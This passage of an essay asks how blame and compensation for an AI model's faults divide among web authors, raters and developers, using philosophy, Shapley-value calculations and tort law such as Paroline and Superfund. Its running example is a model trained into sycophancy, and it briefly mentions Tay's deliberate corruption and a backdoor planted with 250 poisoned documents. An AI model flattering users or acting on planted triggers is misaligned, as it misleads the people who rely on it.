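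Floridi's approach could work among companies. If one firm collects the text, another hires the raters and a third trains the model, each can inspect the others' work and refuse to deal with a careless partner. The approach would have little effect on web authors. They do not know which models were trained on their pages, nobody tells them about the errors, and many of them are dead. The comparison with back-propagation also fails for these authors. Back-propagation adjusts each connection according to its effect on the error, and a typical page's effect would be close to nothing, whereas Floridi assigns every node full responsibility.

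### Credit and blame

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023) that credit and blame do not have to match. If so, web authors who escape blame when a model behaves badly may still be able to claim credit when it behaves well. The paper itself is about people who use a model to produce text. Someone who has a model write a good essay deserves less credit than someone who wrote it unaided, because credit depends on effort and skill. But if the essay contains a dangerous falsehood, the user may deserve as much blame as any other author, since publishing something without checking it takes only carelessness.

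The same reasoning applies to training, although Porsdam Mann and colleagues were not writing about it. A physicist whose old lecture notes helped a model solve a problem did not achieve the solution, and a novelist whose old story helped it misbehave was not careless, so neither deserves credit or blame for what the model did. A developer, however, may deserve only part of the credit for a model's ability, if much of it came from other people's writing, yet still deserve blame for failing to check what that writing had taught the model.

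Authors can therefore refuse blame for a model's faults and still ask for payment. Their claim to payment depends on the developer having used their work, whether or not they deserve credit for what the model does.

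## Can blame be divided into shares?

Suppose 700 raters deserve some blame for a model that flatters its users. The obvious way to divide the blame is equally, which gives each rater a seven-hundredth, so little that hardly anyone would bother to blame a particular rater. This assumes that every harm comes with a fixed amount of blame, so each person's share shrinks as more people contribute.

### Can two people both be fully to blame?

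The philosopher Michael Zimmerman rejected the assumption that an outcome carries a fixed amount of blame in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). Suppose two assassins, working independently, shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill. If the death carried a fixed amount of blame, the second assassin's presence would halve the first's blame. But it doesn't change what the first assassin did, what he intended or how deadly his bullet was. Zimmerman concluded that people don't become less responsible for an outcome merely because others are responsible too, so both assassins can be fully to blame.

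The question is harder if the victim is unusually tough and it takes both bullets to kill. Zimmerman thought each assassin is fully responsible here as well. Whether a shot kills always depends on other conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest, and nobody would excuse a killer because the victim had no vest. Zimmerman saw no reason it should matter that one of the conditions is another person's shot.

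The philosopher Alex Kaiserman agrees with Zimmerman when either bullet would have been enough to kill, but not when it takes both. The missing vest is part of the background, while the other bullet is a cause in its own right, so each assassin only partly caused the death. Each is therefore less responsible than a lone killer would be. This reduction doesn't depend on anyone else being to blame. An assassin's responsibility would be just as small if the other bullet had come from a gun that went off by accident on a shelf.

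On Kaiserman's view, having 699 fellow raters does not excuse a rater who knowingly approved flattery, because the others do not change what that rater did. The rater might be less responsible, though, if their own ratings contributed very little.

### How much of a cause is each person?

*Proportionality* is the principle that people's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to their causal contribution. To judge whether it is true, we need a way to determine how much someone contributed. Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* finds the principle plausible but very hard to apply. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) calls a similar principle for members of groups the *dilution principle*.

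How much each of the two assassins caused the death depends on what causing a death means. If it means supplying what produces the death, each assassin is more of a cause when one bullet is enough, since each supplied everything needed. If it means making a difference, each is more of a cause when it takes both bullets, since either assassin could then have saved the victim by not shooting. Bernstein finds both views reasonable and sees no clear rule for choosing between them.

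Either way, the assassins' responsibility depends on the victim's toughness, which they know nothing about. Bernstein calls this *proportionality luck*. Raters similarly don't know how many tilted ratings it takes to make a model sycophantic. If their blame were exactly proportional to their causal contribution, two equally careless raters on different projects could deserve very different amounts of blame just because the developers used different training settings.

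That is hard to accept for blame but less troubling for compensation, which already depends heavily on luck. A driver who runs a red light and hits a parked van has to pay for the damage, while an equally reckless driver who hits nothing owes nothing.

### Compensation has to add up

Compensation also differs from blame in having a fixed total. If a flattering model persuades a user to make an investment that loses $70,000, the payments should total $70,000. It makes sense to say that each of 700 contributors is fully to blame, but if each of them paid in full, the user would receive $49 million.

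*Partial Liability* (Kaiserman, 2017) proposes that defendants should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. It bases this on corrective justice, the idea that people should repair the losses they have wrongfully caused. Kaiserman's measure compares how close each cause came to being enough for the outcome. In a car-crash example, for which the journal printed a correction, the figures for two causes are 0.9 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of about 82 and 18 percent.

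If the smaller cause was nobody's fault, the principle leaves the injured person to bear 18 percent of the loss. That may be acceptable when that cause is bad weather, but it is more troubling when a company has built a product from thousands of innocent contributions, because the people the product harms could receive little compensation.

### Three measures

Several measures quantify causal contributions. To define them, let v(S) be 1 if the group of participants S would have produced the fault on its own, and 0 if not. Let N be the group of all n participants.

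The *leave-one-out effect* is the change in the outcome when we remove one participant, i, and keep everything else:

v(N) − v(N without i)

This is the ordinary test of whether someone made a difference. It gives 0 to every participant who was not strictly necessary.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a *degree of responsibility* that is less strict. It equals

1 / (k + 1)

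where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the participant's act became decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so the degree is 1/6. An act that was not a cause at all gets 0.

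People's judgments follow this pattern fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which groups counted triangles and participants judged how responsible each member was for the result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgments better than either the leave-one-out test or a measure of how far each member's count was from the correct number. The experiment doesn't show whether people are right to assign responsibility this way.

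The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, imagines the participants joining one at a time in random order. At some point the group becomes large enough to produce the fault, and the participant who has just joined is the one who completed it. A participant's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which that participant completes the group. As a formula, it is the sum

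φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

over all groups S that do not include i. Here |S| is the number of people in S, and the part with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the whole result. A participant who makes no difference to any group must get nothing, and two participants who always make the same difference must get equal shares. If we add two results, such as the losses of two users, each participant's share of the total must equal the sum of their shares of the two results. Compensation requires the first condition. But using the Shapley value to divide blame assumes that there is a fixed amount to divide, which Zimmerman denied.

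### 700 raters and one developer

Suppose that 700 raters favored flattering answers, that 500 would have been enough to make the model sycophantic, and that the developer decided to train on their ratings. Without that decision, the model would not have become sycophantic.

If we remove one rater, 699 remain, which is more than enough to produce the same behavior. The leave-one-out effect is therefore 0 for every rater and 1 for the developer. The raters' effects also sum to 0, although the model would have been fine without the raters as a group. Each rater could use this measure to make the same defense as Parfit's torturers.

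Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, each rater's degree of responsibility is 1/201, or about 0.005, because 200 other raters would have to judge differently before that rater became decisive. The developer's degree is 1. The raters' degrees add up to about 3.5 and everyone's to about 4.5, so they are not shares of a whole.

Each participant's Shapley value here is the probability that they complete the group when all 701 participants join in random order. The developer completes it if at least 500 raters have already joined. The number of raters ahead of the developer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 700, and 201 of these 701 possibilities are 500 or more, so the developer's share is 201/701, or about 29 percent. The raters split the remaining 71 percent equally, at about 0.1 percent each.

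Now suppose it took all 700 raters to make the model sycophantic. The developer has acted no differently, but its Shapley share falls from 29 percent to 1/701, or about 0.14 percent, the same as each rater's. Everyone is now necessary, so the developer always makes the same difference as any rater, and the conditions require equal shares. The formula leaves out the fact that the developer wrote the instructions, saw all the ratings and chose how strongly to train on them.

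The result also depends on who counts as one participant. The developer's decision might have required ten employees, any of whom could have stopped it. If we count them separately and again assume that 500 raters are enough, a rater can complete the group only when all ten employees have already joined. Each employee joins before the 500th rater about 71 percent of the time, but all ten join before that rater only about 3 percent of the time, so the employees' joint share is about 97 percent. If we count the developer as one participant and all the raters as a single contracting firm, the developer and the firm get half each.

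| Participants | Leave-one-out effect (rater, developer) | Degree of responsibility (rater, developer) | Shapley value of each rater | Shapley value of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 raters, of whom 500 are enough, and the developer | 0, 1 | 1/201, 1 | 0.10% | 29% |
| 700 raters, all necessary, and the developer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 700 raters, of whom 500 are enough, and ten necessary employees | 0, 1 for each employee | 1/201, 1 for each employee | 0.005% | 97% in total |
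| One firm that supplies all the ratings, and the developer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 50% for the firm | 50% |

The developer's lawyer would want to count the company as one participant and each rater separately, while the raters' lawyer would want to count every employee who signed off on the training. Both counts are defensible, since a company acts as one body and its employees could each have refused. But if a formula can assign the same company anywhere from 29 to 97 percent of the blame for the same decision, its precision is misleading.

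The choice of measure matters just as much. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) surveys many proposals for measuring degrees of causation and finds that they give very different results. One, from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, counts how many of an outcome's different sets of causes each participant belongs to. Here each set consists of the developer and 500 raters. The developer belongs to every set and each rater to five-sevenths of them, so the developer is only 1.4 times as much of a cause as a rater. The ratio is 201 on Chockler and Halpern's measure and about 281 on the Shapley value.

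Baron and colleagues conclude that causation doesn't come in degrees. They use their own paper as an example, imagining that one author had the idea, another worked the most hours and a third wrote most of the words. We cannot say who contributed most until someone specifies whether they mean ideas, hours or words, and specifying "most causing" doesn't help.

### What the participants knew

None of the numbers so far depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

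Suppose a rater knows that 500 tilted raters are enough, but has no idea how many of the other 699 will favor flattery and considers every number equally likely. If fewer than 499 do, the model turns out fine and the rater is responsible for nothing. If exactly 499 do, the rater is decisive and the degree of responsibility is 1. With each further tilted rater it falls to 1/2, then 1/3, and so on down to 1/201. The rater's degree of blame is the average over all 700 possibilities:

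(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/201) / 700 ≈ 0.008

This is more than the 0.005 that the rater turned out to bear, because the rater could not be sure there would be 200 tilted ratings to spare. If the rater had no reason to think the ratings could make a model sycophantic, the degree of blame would be 0.

Chockler and Halpern add that it may be better to ask what a person should have known, in which case culpable ignorance would not lower the degree of blame. The developer had all 700 raters' work and could have measured the tilt. If it should have known that training on these ratings would produce a sycophantic model, its degree of blame is 1.

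Even so, this measure does not measure wrongdoing. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life has a degree of blame of 1 for the loss of the leg. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, and suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure of responsibility. They also point out that it gives the only voter in a 1–0 election the same responsibility as each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election. One of the two researchers was therefore working on a definition based on the Shapley value, which would divide responsibility among the 100 voters.

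*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the theory that accounts for how normal or typical an event is, since this affects what people call a cause. This brings the theory closer to everyday judgment. It also means that our views about how people ought to behave can influence what we count as normal, before we calculate anything.

### Dividing a fault between the algorithm and the data

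In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021) applied the Shapley value to real machine-learning models. They wanted to settle a common argument about whether to blame a model's bias on the training data or on the designers' choice of algorithm. Their method, Extended Shapley, treats the algorithm as a participant alongside the individual pieces of data. It measures the algorithm against a baseline the analyst chooses, such as a standard or ideal method.

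The algorithm's share is the average difference between its performance and the baseline's over random subsets of the data. To draw each subset, one picks a size at random, from zero to the full set, and then picks that many examples. The data's share is the rest of the final result.

Yona and colleagues trained a simple model to recognize gender from 1,000 photographs, of which 21 percent showed women and 5 percent showed Black people. On a more balanced set of test photographs, the model was 94 percent accurate overall, but 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. As a baseline, the researchers used a hypothetical, perfectly fair algorithm, such as one that gives everyone the same label. Extended Shapley assigned 22.1 points of this gap to the algorithm and only 0.8 to the data.

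The designers' share is this high largely because of the choice of baseline. An algorithm that gives everyone the same label is equally fair whatever data it receives. The 22.1 points are therefore the average gap when the model learns from random subsets of the photographs, and the 0.8 points are how much the gap on the full set exceeds that average. Most of these subsets are about as unbalanced as the full set, so the calculation barely tests what would have happened with a balanced collection. The values of individual photographs suggest that balance would have helped, since pictures of Black women improved fairness the most and pictures of men made it worse.

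The division also leaves out some contributors. The model used measurements of the photographs produced by another network, which had been trained on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces. Any bias from those pictures counts toward the algorithm's share, so the people who collected and labeled them get no share of their own.

Another experiment used artificial data in which some training examples had the wrong labels. The baseline could only separate the two classes with a straight line, so it was too simple to learn the errors and scored 100 percent on correctly labeled test data. A more flexible algorithm learned the errors and scored 80 percent. An ordinary comparison would attribute the entire 20-point drop to the algorithm. Extended Shapley attributed only part of it to the algorithm and the rest to the data, which is sensible because the failure required both the wrong labels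 and an algorithm able to learn them.

One of the method's conditions gives a share of zero to any designer whose algorithm performs exactly like the baseline. Yona and colleagues adopted it so that nobody could claim credit for copying an existing method. That is reasonable for credit but has an odd result for blame. If the baseline is the industry's usual training method, and that method tends to produce sycophantic models, a developer that copies it gets no share of the blame for the sycophancy.

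Exact Shapley values would require a result for every possible subset of the data, so Yona and colleagues estimate them from a sample of random orders. They also stop adding data once performance is close to its final level and count the remaining contributions in that order as zero. This makes the calculation feasible for small models with 50,000 training examples. It would be far harder for a language model, where even the effect of leaving out one example is difficult to estimate.

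Yona and colleagues offer the method mainly as a diagnostic tool and recognize that its modeling assumptions may limit it. It may well be useful for finding out which data to fix. To hold someone responsible, we would also need to know who could have chosen a different algorithm or better data, and whether they should have.

### Adding fault to the shares

One response, suggested by Chockler and Halpern, is to give some contributions more weight than others. A participant's degree of responsibility then becomes w / (w + W), where w is the weight of the participant's contribution and W is the smallest total weight of other contributions that would have to change to make it decisive. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100, and either load alone would break it, their degrees of responsibility are 0.9 and 0.1.

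In Chockler and Halpern's example, the porch can bear 999 pounds, so only both loads together break it. Both contributions are then decisive, W is 0, and the formula seems to give each person a score of 1 regardless of weight. In any case, these weights measure the size of a contribution, not how wrong it was, so a conscientious rater who judged 10,000 pairs would get a larger share than a dishonest one who judged 100.

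Baron and colleagues suggest looking at whatever makes people more or less responsible, without first turning it into a degree of causation. Sometimes this is the amount of harm each person caused. If two factories pollute a lake and one discharges far more, we can compare the amounts. At other times it is negligence. In one of their examples, a company goes bankrupt after one director's mild carelessness costs it a million dollars and another's outrageous recklessness costs it a hundred thousand. If we care about negligence, the second director is more responsible, despite losing less money.

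We could also combine causal shares with fault by multiplying each participant's Shapley value by a fault grade between 0 and 1, then rescaling the products to add up to 100 percent. Suppose that 690 of the 700 raters had a slight bias they could not have noticed, and the other 10 knowingly approved flattery to save time. The 690 get a grade of 0, the 10 get a grade of 1, and the developer gets, say, 0.5. After rescaling, the developer bears about 93 percent of the blame and each of the 10 raters about 0.7 percent.

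Nobody can calculate the grade of 0.5, and the developer's share depends heavily on it. With a grade of 0.1, the share would fall to about 74 percent. The formula still requires a judgment about what the developer should have done, and expressing that judgment as a number makes it look like a measurement.

Rescaling also raises each careless rater's share from 0.1 to 0.7 percent, because 690 colleagues turned out to be innocent. If the shares are meant to measure blame, this repeats the mistake Zimmerman identified, since the innocence of others doesn't make a careless rater's conduct any worse. But rescaling may still be a fair way to divide the bill. Without it, the careless raters and the developer would pay only their original shares, and the user who lost $70,000 would recover about $21,000. Someone has to bear the remaining $49,000, as in any case where courts apportion damages, and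 there is a good case for choosing the people at fault over the person they harmed.

### When nobody is responsible

If no participant is at fault, every grade is 0, and the formula has nothing to divide. Braham and van Hees call such a case a *responsibility void*. In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), they look for committee decisions for which no member can be held morally responsible. On their account, a member is morally responsible only if their act helped to cause the outcome and they had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing to it.

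The philosopher Philip Pettit has discussed a voting pattern that shows how a responsibility void might arise. Suppose three managers decide whether to release a model by voting separately on whether it is secure, accurate and free of excessive flattery. One manager's only objection is that the model is insecure, another's is that it is inaccurate, and the third's is that it flatters users too much. The model therefore passes each vote two to one, and the company releases it even though all three managers think it should be held back. Each manager voted honestly and could have opposed the release only by misreporting an opinion.

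But this case may not be a true void, because the managers could have objected once they saw the result, and whoever designed the procedure could have added a final vote on the release. Philosophers call this reasoning *tracing*. Drunk drivers may have no real control when they crash, but we trace their responsibility back to the decision to drink.

Pettit's example of a ferry disaster shows how difficult tracing can be in practice. In 1987 the *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The inquiry found failures in design, monitoring and safety procedures, and ships had sailed with open doors before. Prosecutors charged seven people with manslaughter, but the cases collapsed. The company's internal communication was so poor that the prosecutors could not prove the defendants had known about the earlier incidents.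 The bad organization that had helped to cause the disaster therefore also helped to protect the company's staff. Tracing would mean looking further back, to the people who should have set up a system for reporting such incidents.

Braham and van Hees later described a related danger in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), which is that responsibility can be fragmented, with different people responsible for different features of an outcome. At a developer, one team might be responsible for the choice of raters, another for the strength of training and a third for the release date, while nobody is responsible for the finished model's flattery.

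Small contributors can easily form a void among themselves. If all 700 raters had a bias too slight to notice, none of them had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing to the result, and none is to blame. But the developer could have examined the ratings together and tested the model, so there is no void in the case as a whole. A complete void would require that nobody at the developer could have foreseen or prevented the fault either, now or earlier. OpenAI could not have claimed that about its GPT-4o update, because its own testers had noticed that something was off.

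Even if no individual were to blame, we would not have to divide the company's responsibility among its members. A fine on a company does hurt employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong, which is part of Thompson's objection to blaming organizations. Imprisoning a parent also hurts the children, but it does not make them share the guilt.

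## How does the law divide one harm among many wrongdoers?

A court that finds several people liable for an injury has to decide how much each of them owes, even though philosophers can leave open whether blame divides into shares. It usually turns to tort law, which lets people claim compensation from those who wronged them. The rules described here are mainly American.

### What an injured person must prove

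Suppose a flattering model encourages a user to make a bad investment, and the user sues everyone who contributed to the model. The usual claim would be negligence. In *Factual Causation*, the legal scholar Stapleton lists five elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation, the scope of liability, and damage of a kind for which the law allows a claim.

Anyone who acts owes everyone else a duty to take care not to cause physical injury. Stapleton notes that the law is more complex for purely financial loss. The investor might therefore fail at this first step, while a user who took a dangerous dose of medicine on a model's advice would have a better chance.

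Breach means failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. Most claims against web authors would fail on breach, because it is hard to say what a careful novelist or forum poster should have done differently.

The breach also determines what the injured person must prove about causation. In Stapleton's example, someone drives at 40 miles an hour where 30 would have been reasonable, and hits a child who darts into the road. Courts ask whether the extra ten miles an hour caused the collision, not whether driving did. Similarly, a rater who judged 10,000 pairs of answers and rushed through 100 could be liable only for the effect of the rushed 100.

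The usual test of factual causation is whether the harm would have happened but for the breach. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court applied this test to the death of Laura Doull, who had blood clots in her lungs. The jury found that a nurse practitioner had negligently failed to diagnose the clots, but that this failure had not caused Doull's death. An expert had testified that the disease was already too advanced for an earlier diagnosis to have helped. The court upheld the verdict, so Doull's family received nothing.

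Even when someone's conduct is proven to have caused a harm, the connection can be too remote for liability. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a crime victim who has a car accident on the way to therapy. The accident wouldn't have happened without the crime, but it would be strange to make the criminal pay for it. Courts usually ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the risk that made the conduct wrongful. If someone carelessly posted wrong car repair advice on a forum in the 1990s, that risk was that other drivers would be misled, not that a machine would learn to mislead people decades later.

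### When one wrongdoer owes everything

If five people agree to beat someone up, each is liable for all the injuries, no matter who landed which blow. Lawyers call this *acting in concert*. The users who organized on 4chan to corrupt Microsoft's chatbot Tay resemble such a group. Paid raters also work on a common project, but it is lawful, so one rater's carelessness would not make the others liable.

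People who have never met can also each owe the full amount if their separate wrongs cause a single, indivisible injury. For example, two careless drivers might collide and break a pedestrian's leg. The Supreme Court of Virginia, in *Ford Motor Company v. Boomer* (2013), cites a 1916 precedent that lets the injured person recover the entire loss from any one of the negligent parties. Testimony before the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2002) cites a ruling that an injured person can collect the whole judgment even from a wrongdoer who contributed only a small part of the harm.

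This rule, called *joint and several liability*, does not apply if the harm can be divided. Stapleton's examples of divisible harm are deafness and pneumoconiosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Both can get worse with further exposure, so each employer pays only for the part it caused. According to a rule quoted by Schachtman Law, courts divide damages when the harms are distinct or when they have a reasonable basis for determining how much each cause contributed.

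A wrongdoer who has paid more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others, a right called *contribution*. Under *comparative fault*, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. The injured person may receive a percentage too, which reduces the award. These percentages can be small. In *Rutherford*, a case described in California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer's *Causation*, a jury assigned an asbestos company 1.2 percent, and California's highest court upheld the figure. Juries set these percentages by judgment, without a formula like the Shapley value.

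Under *several liability*, each wrongdoer pays only its own share of the damages from the start. Many American states have moved to this rule for some or all cases, largely because defendants complained about paying for other people's wrongs.

### One award under both rules

Suppose the user loses $100,000. The jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to a company that supplied careless ratings, 10 percent to a firm that sold the developer bad data, and 10 percent to the user, who ignored a clear warning. The user can therefore claim $90,000, but the ratings company is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

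| | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays in the end | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Data firm pays in the end | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Ratings company pays | $0 | $0 |
| User receives | $90,000 | $60,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the user can collect the full $90,000 from the developer. The developer can then recover $10,000 from the data firm but nothing from the ratings company, so the developer bears the ratings company's $30,000 share. Some jurisdictions would divide that share between the two solvent defendants in proportion to their fault, so the developer would pay $75,000 in total and the data firm $15,000. Under several liability, the user bears the missing $30,000.

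If the developer went bankrupt too, the data firm would owe $90,000 under the first rule, despite having only a tenth of the fault. Under the second rule, the user would receive only $10,000. The rules differ in whether the remaining wrongdoers or the user must bear the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay.

Neither rule works well for small contributors. If 1,000 careless individuals took the data firm's place, each with a hundredth of a percent of the fault, each one would owe only $10 under several liability, which is not worth suing for. If the companies were bankrupt and the individuals were jointly and severally liable, the user could demand $90,000 from one who owned a house. That person would then have to pursue the other 999 for $10 each, and could never recover the $80,000 that the companies should have paid.

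### Causes that are redundant or too small

The but-for test fails when there are more causes than the harm required. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each person who started a fire could say that the house would have burned anyway, so the test would excuse them both.

American courts often look for guidance to the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, an organization of lawyers, judges and academics. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* keeps the but-for test as the general rule but adds that, in cases like the two fires, each act counts as a cause if it would have been enough on its own to cause the harm.

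A comment in this Restatement extends the idea to acts that are not enough on their own. In its example, three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls over. Any two of them could have moved it, but no one could have done so alone. Each person still counts as a cause, because each belongs to a group whose combined force was enough. This reasoning is much like the NESS test.

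Stapleton thinks courts should say openly that any contribution to an outcome is a cause. If five committee members vote to expel someone when three votes would have been enough, each of the five votes contributed to the expulsion. In *Paroline*, however, the majority called such tests "a kind of legal fiction", useful for making sure that victims of many wrongdoers get something. Treating contribution as a fiction allowed the majority to stop using it when the results became too harsh, whereas a court that treats it as a fact has to recognize it however many contributors there are.

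Some courts are stricter. The Virginia case concerned James Lokey, a state trooper who had spent years watching mechanics blow asbestos dust out of car brakes and later died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The court held that exposure to each defendant's product must have been enough by itself to cause the disease. It declined to use another comment in the Restatement, which covers exposures that together reach the level needed to cause an illness, because mesothelioma had no medically established threshold. If each contribution had to be sufficient by itself, hardly any single web page or rating could count as a cause of a model's behavior.

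The Petrie-Flom Center (2022), a health-law center at Harvard, reported that critics were urging the American Law Institute to drop the rule for redundant causes from its Restatement. The Center thought the rule might help people who had caught COVID-19 but could not show which careless person or business had infected them.

Under Section 36 of the Restatement, someone whose negligence made only a trivial contribution to a harm is not liable if the harm had more causes than it needed. *Paroline* describes such a contribution as one that "pales by comparison" with the others. The protection does not cover a small act that was necessary for the harm. If the harm required exactly 1,000 bad pages and only 1,000 existed, each negligent author would lose the protection, although the same author might have kept it had there been 5,000.

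The words "by comparison" matter when every contribution is small. *Paroline* also cites a Restatement note on a case with two dozen small contributions. The note calls it "obviously untenable" to conclude that none of them was a cause. A thousand equally small contributions do not pale beside one another, so section 36 should not excuse them all. But one page does pale beside the developer's decision to collect billions of pages and train a model on them. Section 36 would therefore probably protect even a careless author, if the court compared the author with the developer and not just with other authors.

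### Two images among thousands of offenders

*Paroline* involved a harm that thousands of people had contributed to. A woman known in the case as Amy was sexually abused as a child by her uncle, who made images of the abuse. She seemed to be recovering until, at 17, she learned that the images were circulating online. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty in 2009 to possessing child sexual abuse images, two of which showed her. She sought almost $3.4 million from him for lost income and future treatment. Both sides agreed that she did not know who he was.

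A federal statute required offenders to pay victims the "full amount" of their losses from the offense. The trial court awarded nothing because prosecutors could not show which losses would not have occurred without Paroline's offense. The appeals court held him liable for all of the losses. The Supreme Court rejected both results by five votes to four.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, accepted that the but-for test could not be met, since thousands of others would have seen the images anyway. The rule for two fires did not apply either, because possessing two images was not enough to cause all of Amy's losses. The remaining theory, illustrated by the car on the mountain, treats people as causes because of what they did together. Kennedy thought its principle sound, since otherwise someone harmed by many wrongdoers would be worse off than someone harmed by one. But he thought that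 making Paroline pay for all the losses would stretch the theory too far. Paroline had no contact with most of the other offenders and no practical way to recover money from them, and so large a penalty might conflict with the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

The Court therefore told judges to order an amount that matches the defendant's "relative role in the causal process". The amount should be neither severe nor token. Judges may consider how many other offenders have been or are likely to be convicted, how many people were probably involved in total, how many images the defendant had, and whether he distributed them or had any part in making them. The Court refused to turn these factors into a formula.

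Chief Justice Roberts, in a dissent joined by two other justices, found the factors sensible but saw no basis for them in the statute, which required proof of the losses that Paroline's offense had caused. He thought nobody could prove that amount, so any figure would be arbitrary. When trial courts had awarded Amy less than her full losses, the amounts had ranged from $50 to $530,000. Her lawyers had estimated that Paroline's strictly proportional share would be 1/71,000 of the losses, or $47. Roberts did not see how a court that assessed Paroline's role fairly could award more than a trivial amount.

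Justice Sotomayor dissented in the opposite direction, reading "full amount" literally, and would have made Paroline liable for the whole $3.4 million. She thought it perverse for a victim to receive less because more people had wronged her. She also argued that people who trade such images act in concert even without a plan, because they know that others are doing the same and that together they cause the harm. To avoid ruining defendants, judges could spread the payments over time. Even a wealthy defendant might pay about $56,000 a year, to match Amy's losses as they arose. Payments from other offenders would reduce the burden.

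In 2018, Congress passed a statute named after Amy and two other victims. It kept the Court's test of relative role but requires each defendant to pay at least $3,000, and it ends the defendants' liability once the victim has recovered her full losses. Victims can instead choose a single payment of $35,000 from a fund financed by offenders. At $3,000 each, about 1,130 convicted offenders would cover Amy's claim. The minimum is more than 60 times Paroline's proportional share, so Congress gave up strict proportionality to make each offender pay a meaningful amount.

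That choice is easy to defend for people who knowingly committed a serious crime. The Court refused token awards partly so that offenders would understand that their conduct has a real victim. That reason doesn't apply to a blogger whose page ended up in a training set, because the blogger has committed no crime. If we divided a loss of $3.4 million equally among the roughly 46 million documents that Tice and colleagues' filter removed, each author would owe about seven cents, and raising that to $3,000 would punish them for lawful writing.

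The approach would fit better if thousands of strangers each knowingly planted a few harmful documents to corrupt a model. Nobody could trace a separate part of the damage to each person, but all of them would have acted wrongly. The Court's factors would still favor larger payments from those who organized the attack or spread the documents widely.

### Letting small polluters settle

American hazardous-waste law has a much harsher default rule. Under the 1980 statute known as Superfund, companies that sent hazardous waste to a contaminated site can be liable for its cleanup even if they were not negligent. According to Waste360's *EPA Encourages Early Superfund Settlements*, each company is jointly and severally liable for the full cost unless the harm is easy to apportion, and the companies can sue one another.

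That gave large polluters a reason to sue hundreds of small ones. Suppose a cleanup costs $20 million and a small workshop sent 0.2 percent of the waste. Its share is $40,000, but its lawyers might cost far more. *De Minimis Settlement Under Superfund* (1992), a study for ACUS, the federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, found that small contributors might spend several times their share on legal and other costs. Congress had responded to this concern in 1986 by making it easier for small contributors to settle early.

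In such a settlement, a minor contributor pays the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a fixed sum, often with a premium in case the cleanup costs more than expected. In return, the government promises not to sue it again over the site, and the other polluters can no longer demand contribution from it for matters the settlement covers. According to EPA's *Unique Parties under Superfund Liability*, these parties have generally contributed less than 1 percent of the waste, and settling with them early lets the agency concentrate on the major polluters.

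To qualify under EPA guidance from 1987, a contribution must be minimal in both amount and toxicity, so a company that sent one barrel of an exceptionally dangerous chemical may not qualify. In 2002 Congress exempted many of the smallest contributors altogether, as EPA's *Settlement Policy on Contribution Waiver Language Regarding De Micromis Parties* describes. The exemption generally covers anyone who sent less than 110 gallons of liquid waste or 200 pounds of solid waste before April 2001, unless that waste added significantly to the cost of the cleanup.

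The two-part test also works well for training data. A typical web page is minor in both quantity and toxicity. The 250 planted documents that created a backdoor were a tiny part of the data, but they were highly "toxic" and should not qualify for lenient treatment. A rule based only on quantity would excuse the person who planted them.

The reason for the settlements applies less easily to AI models. Superfund needs them because it makes almost everyone who sent waste to a site liable. Web authors and raters face no comparable liability for a model's behavior, so copying Superfund would create the problem that the settlements were meant to solve. Settlements might be useful for companies that sell training data if legislators made those companies liable for the whole harm. A supplier of half a percent of the data could then pay a modest sum and leave the dispute to the developer and the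 main suppliers. Individual authors would need an exemption, since even a simple settlement would cost more to arrange than most of them could owe.

### A power company and a glacial lake

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake fed by a melting glacier. He feared that a flood from the lake would destroy the house, so in 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for part of the cost of protecting it. He asked only for a portion equal to RWE's share of global greenhouse gas emissions, according to Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025). CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* reports that this share was originally 0.47 percent but had fallen to 0.38 percent by the end of the case.

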